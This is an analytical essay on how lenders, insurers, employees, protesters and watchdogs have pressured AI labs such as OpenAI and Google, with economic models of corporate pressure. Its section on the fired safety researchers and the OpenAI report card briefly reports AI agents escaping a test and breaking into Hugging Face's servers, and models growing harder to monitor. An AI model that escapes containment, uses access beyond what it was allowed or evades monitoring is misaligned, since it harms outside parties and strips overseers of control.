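A lender can refuse to fund a project before construction begins, as most banks did with the Carmichael mine. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan, which the software company Oracle was to run for OpenAI. Lenders had reportedly asked for stricter terms as they grew more nervous about Oracle's debts. Oracle replied that the developer had chosen another partner and that the project was on schedule. Blue Owl's decision was financial, but the episode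 shows how quickly a developer may be able to replace an investor.

Local opposition to data centres gives campaigners a better argument to use with lenders. Jill Fisch, a professor of business law at the University of Pennsylvania, told Raimonde that residents' objections are a financial risk because they can delay or stop a project. A bank that ignores a petition about superintelligence still has to consider whether a data centre will get its permits. But residents mostly object to higher electricity bills and water use, and a lab can meet those objections by building somewhere else.

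### Insurers' AI exclusions

Some insurers have begun to avoid AI risks without pressure from any campaign. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude claims related to AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

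Insurers can cope with one large claim more easily than with thousands at once. Car crashes mostly happen independently, but a fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses on the same day for all the businesses that rely on it. Insurance exclusions for AI mostly affect those businesses. A law firm that can't insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may use the chatbot less, or ask the lab to accept some of the liability.

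The labs themselves are hard to stop by denying them insurance. American coal mines can't legally operate without it, but AI labs generally can, and the richest can pay claims themselves. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks by late 2025, though one of the paper's sources thought the amount was much lower. Anthropic agreed that year to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and it has since raised more than a hundred times that amount.

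Insurers would have more power over AI labs if the law required labs to insure against serious accidents. An insurer would have a reason to inspect a lab's safety measures before setting a price, and a lab that nobody would insure could not legally operate. Campaigners would first have to persuade a government to pass such a law.

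## Employee pressure inside AI companies

An AI lab can usually find another lender or customer, but it can't easily replace the researchers who know how to train its models. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used that leverage to get their dismissed chief executive back within five days. Lab employees have since won some smaller concessions, but in 2026 Google signed a Pentagon contract over the objections of hundreds of its staff, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

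### What staff can withhold

Few people have trained the largest AI models, and rival companies compete to hire them. During the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, Marc Benioff, the founder of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of anyone who left the lab (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). Offers like this make a threat to quit more believable. Employees also learn what a lab is planning before the public does, so they can object while managers can still change their minds.

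Quitting an AI lab in protest costs an employee much more if she leaves the industry than if she moves to a rival lab. Labs pay partly in shares that employees earn over several years. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a lab has promised a researcher $8 million of shares over four years and she resigns after one. She gives up $6 million. A rival lab that wants her badly enough will make up the loss, but a university or a campaign group can't. Her shares also give her a financial reason to hope that her employer doesn't slow down.

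Employers can fire critics or hold them to secrecy. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes an open letter in which eleven current and former OpenAI employees, and two from Google DeepMind, complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. In its exit papers, OpenAI had also threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped that threat in May 2024, after journalists exposed it.

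AI may itself weaken employees' position, because a lab whose models do much of the research could lose more of its researchers before its work slowed down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the leading labs believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They didn't ask their own employers to slow down, because each company is under pressure not to do so alone.

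### Project Maven

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Management held out at first, and several employees resigned (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). That June Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

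The staff got most of what they asked for, but Google gave up little. The head of its cloud business had told employees the contract was worth only $9 million, though it could have led to larger ones. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir, so the protest changed Google's conduct much more than the military's.

Google dropped its pledge against weapons work in February 2025. The Next Web reported that by then it had a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Split evenly among the four companies involved, that was still hundreds of times the value Google had put on Maven, so *C* in Johnston's rule had grown enormously. The promise staff had won in 2018 was only a company policy, which managers could rewrite.

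### The threat to leave OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. About 95 percent of the staff signed a petition to bring both men back, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Staff threatened to quit unless the board stepped down. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* reported that Ilya Sutskever, a director who had led the move against Altman, also signed the petition.

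Microsoft then promised a job to anyone who left. OpenAI risked losing nearly all its employees to a company that already had access to its technology, and the board gave in. Altman returned, and Sutskever and two other directors lost their seats. Hetzner credits the employees' threat to leave with ending the crisis.

No other group of AI employees has won as much as the OpenAI staff who demanded Sam Altman's return, but their situation was unusual. Almost all of them wanted the same thing, and one employer was ready to hire them all. They also had a financial motive, because Altman's firing endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. A demand for more caution would probably divide the staff, and meeting it might make their shares less valuable. The OpenAI staff forced out directors who were supposed to put the mission before profit, and Hetzner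 reports that people considered two of the replacements friendlier to investors.

Safety researchers who left OpenAI the next year had much less effect. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control superhuman AI, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. A researcher who resigns alone embarrasses the company for a few days and leaves it with one fewer internal critic.

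### The letter backing Anthropic

In February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies' leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* recounts their argument that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in.

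The argument for refusing together was sound, because a lab that refuses alone loses the contract to a competitor and the military gets the technology anyway. But if all the leading labs refuse, the Pentagon has to accept their limits or use a weaker model. The letter had roughly 225 signatures when The Decoder reported on it. It had 666 on 28 February, 573 of them from Google, and eventually nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

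The common front failed almost immediately, when OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract. The letter probably helped tighten the contract's ban on surveillance three days later, but OpenAI still took the work that its employees had asked it not to accept on the Pentagon's terms.

### Google's own Pentagon contract

More than 100 of Google's AI employees had written separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's. Dean was sympathetic, and in March he and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the government (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made his case to Dean over lunch and then messaged the chief executive. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, and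 that nobody evaluated the framework he had proposed.

In a letter on 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to reject a contract for classified military work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They pointed out that Google can't monitor its models on classified networks, which are cut off from the outside, so it would have to trust the Pentagon to respect any limits. Google signed the contract at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), so the negotiations must have been nearly over before the letter appeared.

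The contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but says the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Next Web calls these limits advisory and adds that the government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings. Staff had asked Google to refuse, but it accepted a contract with limits it has little means of enforcing. Google had withdrawn from a $100 million drone swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, but there is no evidence that the protests caused the withdrawal.

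About 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees, or one in 21, signed the Maven letter in 2018. Fewer signed the April 2026 letter, about one in 300. This comparison understates the later protest's strength, because most of the signatories worked with Google's AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026), and such people are harder to replace than the average employee.

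Google's competitors also made refusal less useful. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), an account of BBC interviews, reports that OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and several others signed similar contracts in 2026. The Pentagon could have managed without Google, and an engineer who quit over military work would have found many of the obvious employers doing it too.

A Google director resigned over the contracts in June (Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and two DeepMind employees followed in October. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI. The other, the engineer Sofia Liguori, objected to Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle (2026)) notes that she left over current contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse.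 Liguori told the BBC that she was not supposed to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. Google replied that its policies forbid retaliation and that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles.

### The president's super PAC

OpenAI's staff had more success with a demand that cost the company nothing. It concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Brockman and his wife gave the PAC $25 million in 2025, apart from their donations to Trump's super PAC, and the PAC said they would give another $25 million in 2026. Some employees saw the money as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

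In February Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told staff in a memo that the company would not fund such groups (Gold interviewed him about it in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*). Employees were not satisfied, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed him to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI responded publicly on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stated that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity, that OpenAI did not direct the super PAC, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Shantanu Jain, a researcher at OpenAI, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff.

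The statement left out that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. Transformer also obtained a text message in which Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group, named OpenAI as one of his funders. OpenAI and the super PAC denied that the company had given any money. Leamer may have meant Brockman's donation, but if so, even the network's own staff did not distinguish Brockman's money from OpenAI's.

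Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to employees on Slack that he felt terrible about the "distraction" and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only on 30 September, from the New York Times (Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Two days later, Semafor published an account based on internal messages, under a headline that credited employees with making him back down (Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*).

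Brockman's message supports that reading, because he cited the effect on people at OpenAI as a problem. But the super PAC had expected his second donation by the end of March, so he was already late before the May meeting. He may have had doubts for other reasons, including the QuitGPT boycott, which had demanded that he stop donating. Conceding also saved him $25 million. That equals about a third of what the main super PAC had raised by June, but the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given it twice as much as Brockman withheld.

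Seven employees had meanwhile given more than $215,000 to an opposing super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, which supports stricter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. By the end of June, Guardrails had raised about $742,000, or 1 percent of its rival's $75.8 million. The gifts became public in July, after Brockman's message, so the publicity can't have caused his retreat.

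The most useful concession may have been a less noticed one, over an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees had objected to OpenAI's support for the bill, and within weeks the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, which passed. Transformer reports this sequence but doesn't establish that employees caused the change, and OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a fight with state lawmakers anyway. If employees did influence the decision, they helped change the rules for every lab in Illinois, which no resignation has done.

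### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

News broke at the start of October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

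OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called it a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

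The researchers give a different account. Korbak says his job was to communicate with METR, and that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had done so. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still follow the models' reasoning and catch dangerous behaviour. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. In their joint letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking a story about the monitoring problems of OpenAI's latest models.

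OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access but it didn't, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's accusation has some factual basis in her case, though by her account the mistake was innocent and partly the company's fault. Outsiders can't judge the other two cases without knowing what information OpenAI thinks the men mishandled.

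The three asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for outside evaluators, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. OpenAI defended the dismissals in a statement the next day. Even if the company had good grounds, it hasn't said what they were, so other researchers have to guess which conversations with outsiders could get them fired. In July, Sneha Revanur, who heads the AI policy group Encode, had taken the donations to Guardrails as a sign that staff felt free to oppose their leaders, but after October staff had more reason to be careful.

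### Whether to join or refuse

People who fear advanced AI disagree about whether to work at the labs. Those who would refuse argue that every talented recruit helps a lab move faster, and that safety staff make it look more responsible than it is. They also worry that a recruit's views will shift once she has colleagues she likes and shares worth millions. Turner's experience supports them, since he argued against the Pentagon contract from inside Google, with access to some of its most senior people, and still lost.

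As with the oil company's geologists, a refusal matters only if the lab can't easily hire someone as good. It can for most jobs, and the replacement will probably care less about safety, just as buyers of divested oil shares tend to care less about the climate. The few people who could lead a major training effort could slow a lab noticeably by refusing, at least until AI can do more of their work.

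People who take jobs at AI companies can also do things that those who refuse can't. OpenAI's safety staff studied why its newest models had become harder to monitor, which outsiders could not have done without the company's help. Cerón Uribe stayed at OpenAI and gave at least $428,000 to candidates and groups that favour regulation. Korbak and colleagues, who had more reason than most to give up on OpenAI, urged the people still there to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission".

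Employees who leave AI companies have sometimes started rival labs. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Campaigners who want labs to compete on safety may welcome this, but those who want AI to slow down would have to persuade employees to leave the field for jobs that pay less.

The case for joining an AI company is stronger for safety work than for making models more capable, because a safety researcher does some good even if she never persuades management of anything. Her influence over company policy depends on whether she would leave and how many colleagues would go with her. OpenAI's board gave in when almost the whole staff threatened to leave at once, whereas Google kept its contract when employees resigned one at a time.

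## Protests and watchdog campaigns for safety commitments at AI labs

Unlike employees, campaigners outside the labs can't apply pressure by quitting, so they rely on protests, public letters and complaints to officials. Some ask a lab to publish its safety tests or keep a promise, which it could do without waiting for its competitors. Others ask it to stop building more powerful AI. Labs have made a few concessions to the first group, but they have not stopped building more powerful AI. OpenAI made the biggest concession, when two state attorneys general could block a deal it badly wanted.

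### Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before releasing them and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in the testing.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives a timeline of what followed. Google first explained that the release was "experimental". On 16 April it published a short model card (a document describing a model and its tests), which did not mention outside testers. Twelve days later Google added that it had used outside testers but did not name them.

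PauseAI, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most powerful AI, organised a protest outside DeepMind's London office on 30 June and expected more than 100 people. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI asks Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the agencies and outside groups that test each model. PauseAI's volunteers also emailed their members of parliament. On 29 August, PauseAI UK repeated the requests in its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which was addressed to DeepMind's chief executive and signed by 60 British parliamentarians. The number of parliamentarians who have signed has since risen to 63.

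Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and with outside experts including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This partly met the third ask, but Google admitted that the institute had received the model only after its release, which helped the campaigners' case. Google's statement, also quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), offered no timetable.

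Whether Google broke its commitments depends on the clause. Under the clause on outside evaluations, companies only have to consider them "as appropriate", which gives them a lot of discretion. The clause on explaining governments' involvement is clearer, and Google had declined to answer when journalists asked directly about that involvement. The letter to Hassabis sensibly relied on this second clause.

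Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) came out in November, the same month as the model, and gives detailed results from internal and external tests. But it refers to the external safety testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", and Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers could not judge whether they were trustworthy. In December, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the groups that had tested Google's models, including Gemini 3.

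The campaign may have contributed to this, but California had also passed a law on safety disclosures that September. Naming a few testers is almost no burden for Google, so *C* in Johnston's rule was tiny. The company still took five months to do it, so a hundred protesters and a letter from politicians evidently didn't worry it much.

### A watchdog for safety promises

Tyler Johnston, who proposed that rule, now runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that checks whether AI companies keep their promises, much as animal groups check cage-free pledges. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen Seoul signatories on whether they had published the risk policies due that month. Ten had published incomplete policies or none. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

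Many AI labs' safety policies are too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has followed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve safety policies. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent, three times the median score.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework seemed to require extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards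 applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it had no definitive test for this.

A second accusation, in September, was less open to interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a framework under which it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, came without any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and pointed to its evaluations under a different framework. The Midas Project replied that the other framework doesn't assess loss of control.

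The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI now earns in ten minutes. A formal finding that OpenAI broke a safety law would probably hurt it more, but only the state can seek one. In February the attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating. Watchdogs can catch a lab breaking its own rules, but they can't stop it from weakening them, because the law lets companies choose and change those rules.

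### Keeping the nonprofit in control of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business and make the business an independent for-profit company.

OpenAI could not freely change its nonprofit structure, because the law protects charitable assets. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, in this case everyone. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* describes the two attorneys general as "two officials with the power to block the deal".

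On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations opposed to the plan petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Later that month Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, argued that the plan would transfer control of AGI from a charity to a business. Fortune counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

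On 5 May OpenAI gave way on the main point, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). The civic leaders were not solely responsible. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the letters, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. But OpenAI took the petition seriously enough to send Bonta a rebuttal ten days after changing its plan, complaining of "serious misconceptions" (OpenAI, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

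Johnston's rule explains the concession well. Altman wrote to employees that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, and a normal share structure in place of one that capped investors' profits. A veto by either attorney general would have put both at risk, so *W* was enormous. Leaving the nonprofit in charge meant giving up less, and OpenAI still got to remove the cap.

The officials kept pressing. In September, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they warned OpenAI's board that it had to do better on safety (MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025)). In October they let the restructuring go ahead, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

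- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, and its chair can't sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit must add another director who doesn't sit on the company's board within a year.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before changing the mission or giving up control.

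Much of this already existed. OpenAI's board, for example, had given the safety committee its powers in 2024. The agreement made those powers harder to remove and gave California a contract it can enforce in court.

Critics think the nonprofit's control is mostly nominal. Their *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published on the deal's first anniversary, notes that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. It acknowledges that OpenAI met the requirement for another director who is not on that board by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. It also reports that OpenAI dissolved the team that prepared for severe risks shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that California is investigating the incident. The committee can halt a release, but this power is of little use if it has too few staff to judge when a release is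 unsafe.

During the fight, OpenAI also subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Johnston was The Midas Project's only employee when a man came to his door with legal papers that August. His group had organised a letter with more than 10,000 signatures asking OpenAI to be open about the restructuring (The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode received his subpoena from a sheriff's deputy at dinnertime, according to his account, which is reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

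Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, gave a different explanation, according to The Decoder. He said Encode had sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. That is a reasonable question in a lawsuit, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also demanded Calvin's private messages about SB 53, a bill before the state legislature. Answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time that a group with one employee can hardly spare, so even a justified subpoena could discourage the next campaign.

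### Hunger strikes, an occupation and rallies

Other campaigners want the labs to stop.

| Date | Place | Protesters | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London | A handful of hunger strikers | Stop the race to superintelligent AI |
| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI's Washington office | Over 30 | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI's San Francisco office | About two dozen | A freeze on AI development, and laws from Congress |
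| 14 November 2026 | OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters | About 150 | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence |

Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, and Michael Trazzi spent a week without food outside DeepMind's. Trazzi asked DeepMind to promise to halt work on its most advanced models if the other major labs agreed to do the same. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a one-day protest doesn't pressure a company, and that it takes "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

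The condition made the request much easier to meet, because DeepMind would not have had to fall behind its rivals. DeepMind made no such promise, and Anthropic didn't stop either. Two months later, Google released Gemini 3, which it called its most intelligent model yet.

The Washington occupation was aimed more at politicians. Students from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT entered the lobby of the building with signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator". They stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Four days later, demonstrators dressed as AI agents took balloons into OpenAI's lobby in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*).

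*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) attributes Greg Brockman's retreat from Leading the Future to "intense backlash". The August protests can't have caused his retreat, since he had told staff about it in June.

The October rally was one of many that day across 50 American cities and campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that they were organised by Irreplaceable, a group founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders. Trazzi organised the November rally through a new group, Stop The AI Race, days before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) quotes a former software engineer at the rally on why the demand had moved beyond the labs. He said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only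 the United States does, China gets ahead.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said something similar on 14 September, when he called for federal regulation and for government help in arranging a treaty with China to slow AI development. The August protests may have encouraged him, but so might the Hugging Face break-in or the July statement by AI company employees. His call didn't commit OpenAI to anything unless governments acted, and the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

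### Progress or cover

Campaigners disagree about whether small commitments are worth winning. People who work with the labs can point to the computing power that companies set aside for safety research and the government institutes that now test models. Some of them see protest as a liability. The writer Anton Leicht argued that a mass movement would "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals and make serious organisations look like cranks.

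Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, drew the opposite lesson from the oil industry, that "we shouldn't trust industry". He thinks some people in AI safety wrongly divide the labs into good and bad when all of them are in the same race. On this view, a safety report or a partnership with a government institute can be "safetywashing", which makes a lab look responsible without changing what it does.

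The labs' record on promises to pause supports him. Several had said they would stop development if their models approached certain dangerous abilities, the only kind of promise that would have slowed them down. In July 2026 a panel of reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these promises, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first but got only a C+. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse the change. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so it isn't neutral.

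Small commitments have still been useful where someone could turn them into law. SB 53 enforces the kind of framework that companies first promised voluntarily in Seoul, and The Midas Project could point to a missing risk tier only because a company had published its framework. PauseAI pressed Google on its Seoul promises partly in the hope that holding it to account would make regulation easier to pass. After Google replied, Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and asked for laws instead.

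Demands to stop AI development might also help campaigners win smaller demands through the radical flank effect, as the divestment campaign seems to have done for a carbon tax. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab cites Insulate Britain, whose road blockades the public disliked. Based on its research, her group credits the blockades with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping more moderate groups win policy changes. Nobody has shown that this has happened with AI, and Rogers warns that violence can discredit a whole movement. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist linked to the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

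## Pressure on companies compared with lobbying governments

Climate activists turned to companies because governments had disappointed them. Many of the campaigners outside the AI labs, by contrast, asked companies for restraint first and then asked governments for laws. Research on private politics suggests that the choice between pressuring companies and lobbying governments should depend mostly on how much the demand would cost a company and whether its rivals would have to pay too.

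### Why activists go around governments

In private politics, as Baron uses the term, campaigners have to persuade one company instead of winning a majority in a legislature. They also avoid competing with companies on lobbying, where companies usually outspend them. Between 2002 and 2014, American campaign groups and other non-profits spent about $2.3 billion on lobbying, while American companies spent more than $36 billion. Baron quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote in 2001 that lobbying "takes forever and can easily be counter-lobbied by corporations".

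The drawback is that no court enforces the result, so campaigners have to monitor the company for years, as the animal groups do with cage-free egg pledges.

Pressure on a company can also change how it lobbies politicians. In 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, said it was time to consider policies on climate change, and the company set a target for cutting its emissions. Activists then pressed BP to live up to its new image. Their resolution for BP to phase out oil and gas won only 7 percent of the vote but attracted a lot of attention. In November 2002 BP left the lobbying group that was trying to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling.

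### Companies, activists and regulators wait for one another

In 2017 the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad published a model of how activist pressure on companies interacts with government regulation, which they summarised on the LSE USAPP blog in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018). In the model, a company can permanently regulate itself at any moment. An activist can start and end a boycott, which costs both the activist and the company money. A government can impose a law.

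The company, the activist and the government would each prefer that someone else act first. The company saves money every year it does nothing. The activist would rather not organize a boycott if a law is coming, and the government would rather not write and enforce a law if the company is about to fix the problem itself.

A simplified version of the company's choice shows when it stops waiting. It will regulate itself now, instead of waiting another year, if

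*b* + *p* × *L* ≥ *c*.

Here *c* is the yearly cost of self-regulation, which the company saves by waiting, and *b* is the yearly cost of the boycott to the company. *p* is the chance that a law arrives during the year, and *L* is how much more the law would cost the company than self-regulation, added up over all future years.

Suppose self-regulation costs $10 million a year and a stricter law would cost $30 million. At an interest rate of 10 percent, an extra $20 million a year forever is worth $200 million today, so *L* is $200 million. Without a boycott, the company regulates itself once it thinks the chance of a law is at least 5 percent a year. If the chance is only 2 percent, the threat of a law has an expected cost of $4 million a year, and a boycott costing the company another $6 million a year would be enough to make it act. The left side is Johnston's *W*, with the threat of a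 law counted as part of the pressure.

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that where no regulator is likely to act, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end boycotts, which is good for activists and bad for companies. Where a regulator is active, they regulate themselves to avoid a law. Pressure on companies then benefits them and hurts the activists, who would otherwise have got stricter regulation. The possibility of self-regulation saves the government some work but also causes delay, because everyone has a reason to wait and see whether the company will act.

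Competition matters as well. If many companies sell nearly the same thing, customers can easily join a boycott, and a company with thin profit margins may never win them back. Shell was in that position in 1995. Governments supported its plan to sink the Brent Spar, so Greenpeace had little choice but to appeal to drivers. Nestlé was much stronger in its markets, and it withstood boycotts over how it sold infant formula for more than a decade, until regulators in many countries stepped in. Four companies dominate the American airline industry, and boycotts of them rarely get started. These cases fit the model, but the economists chose them to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

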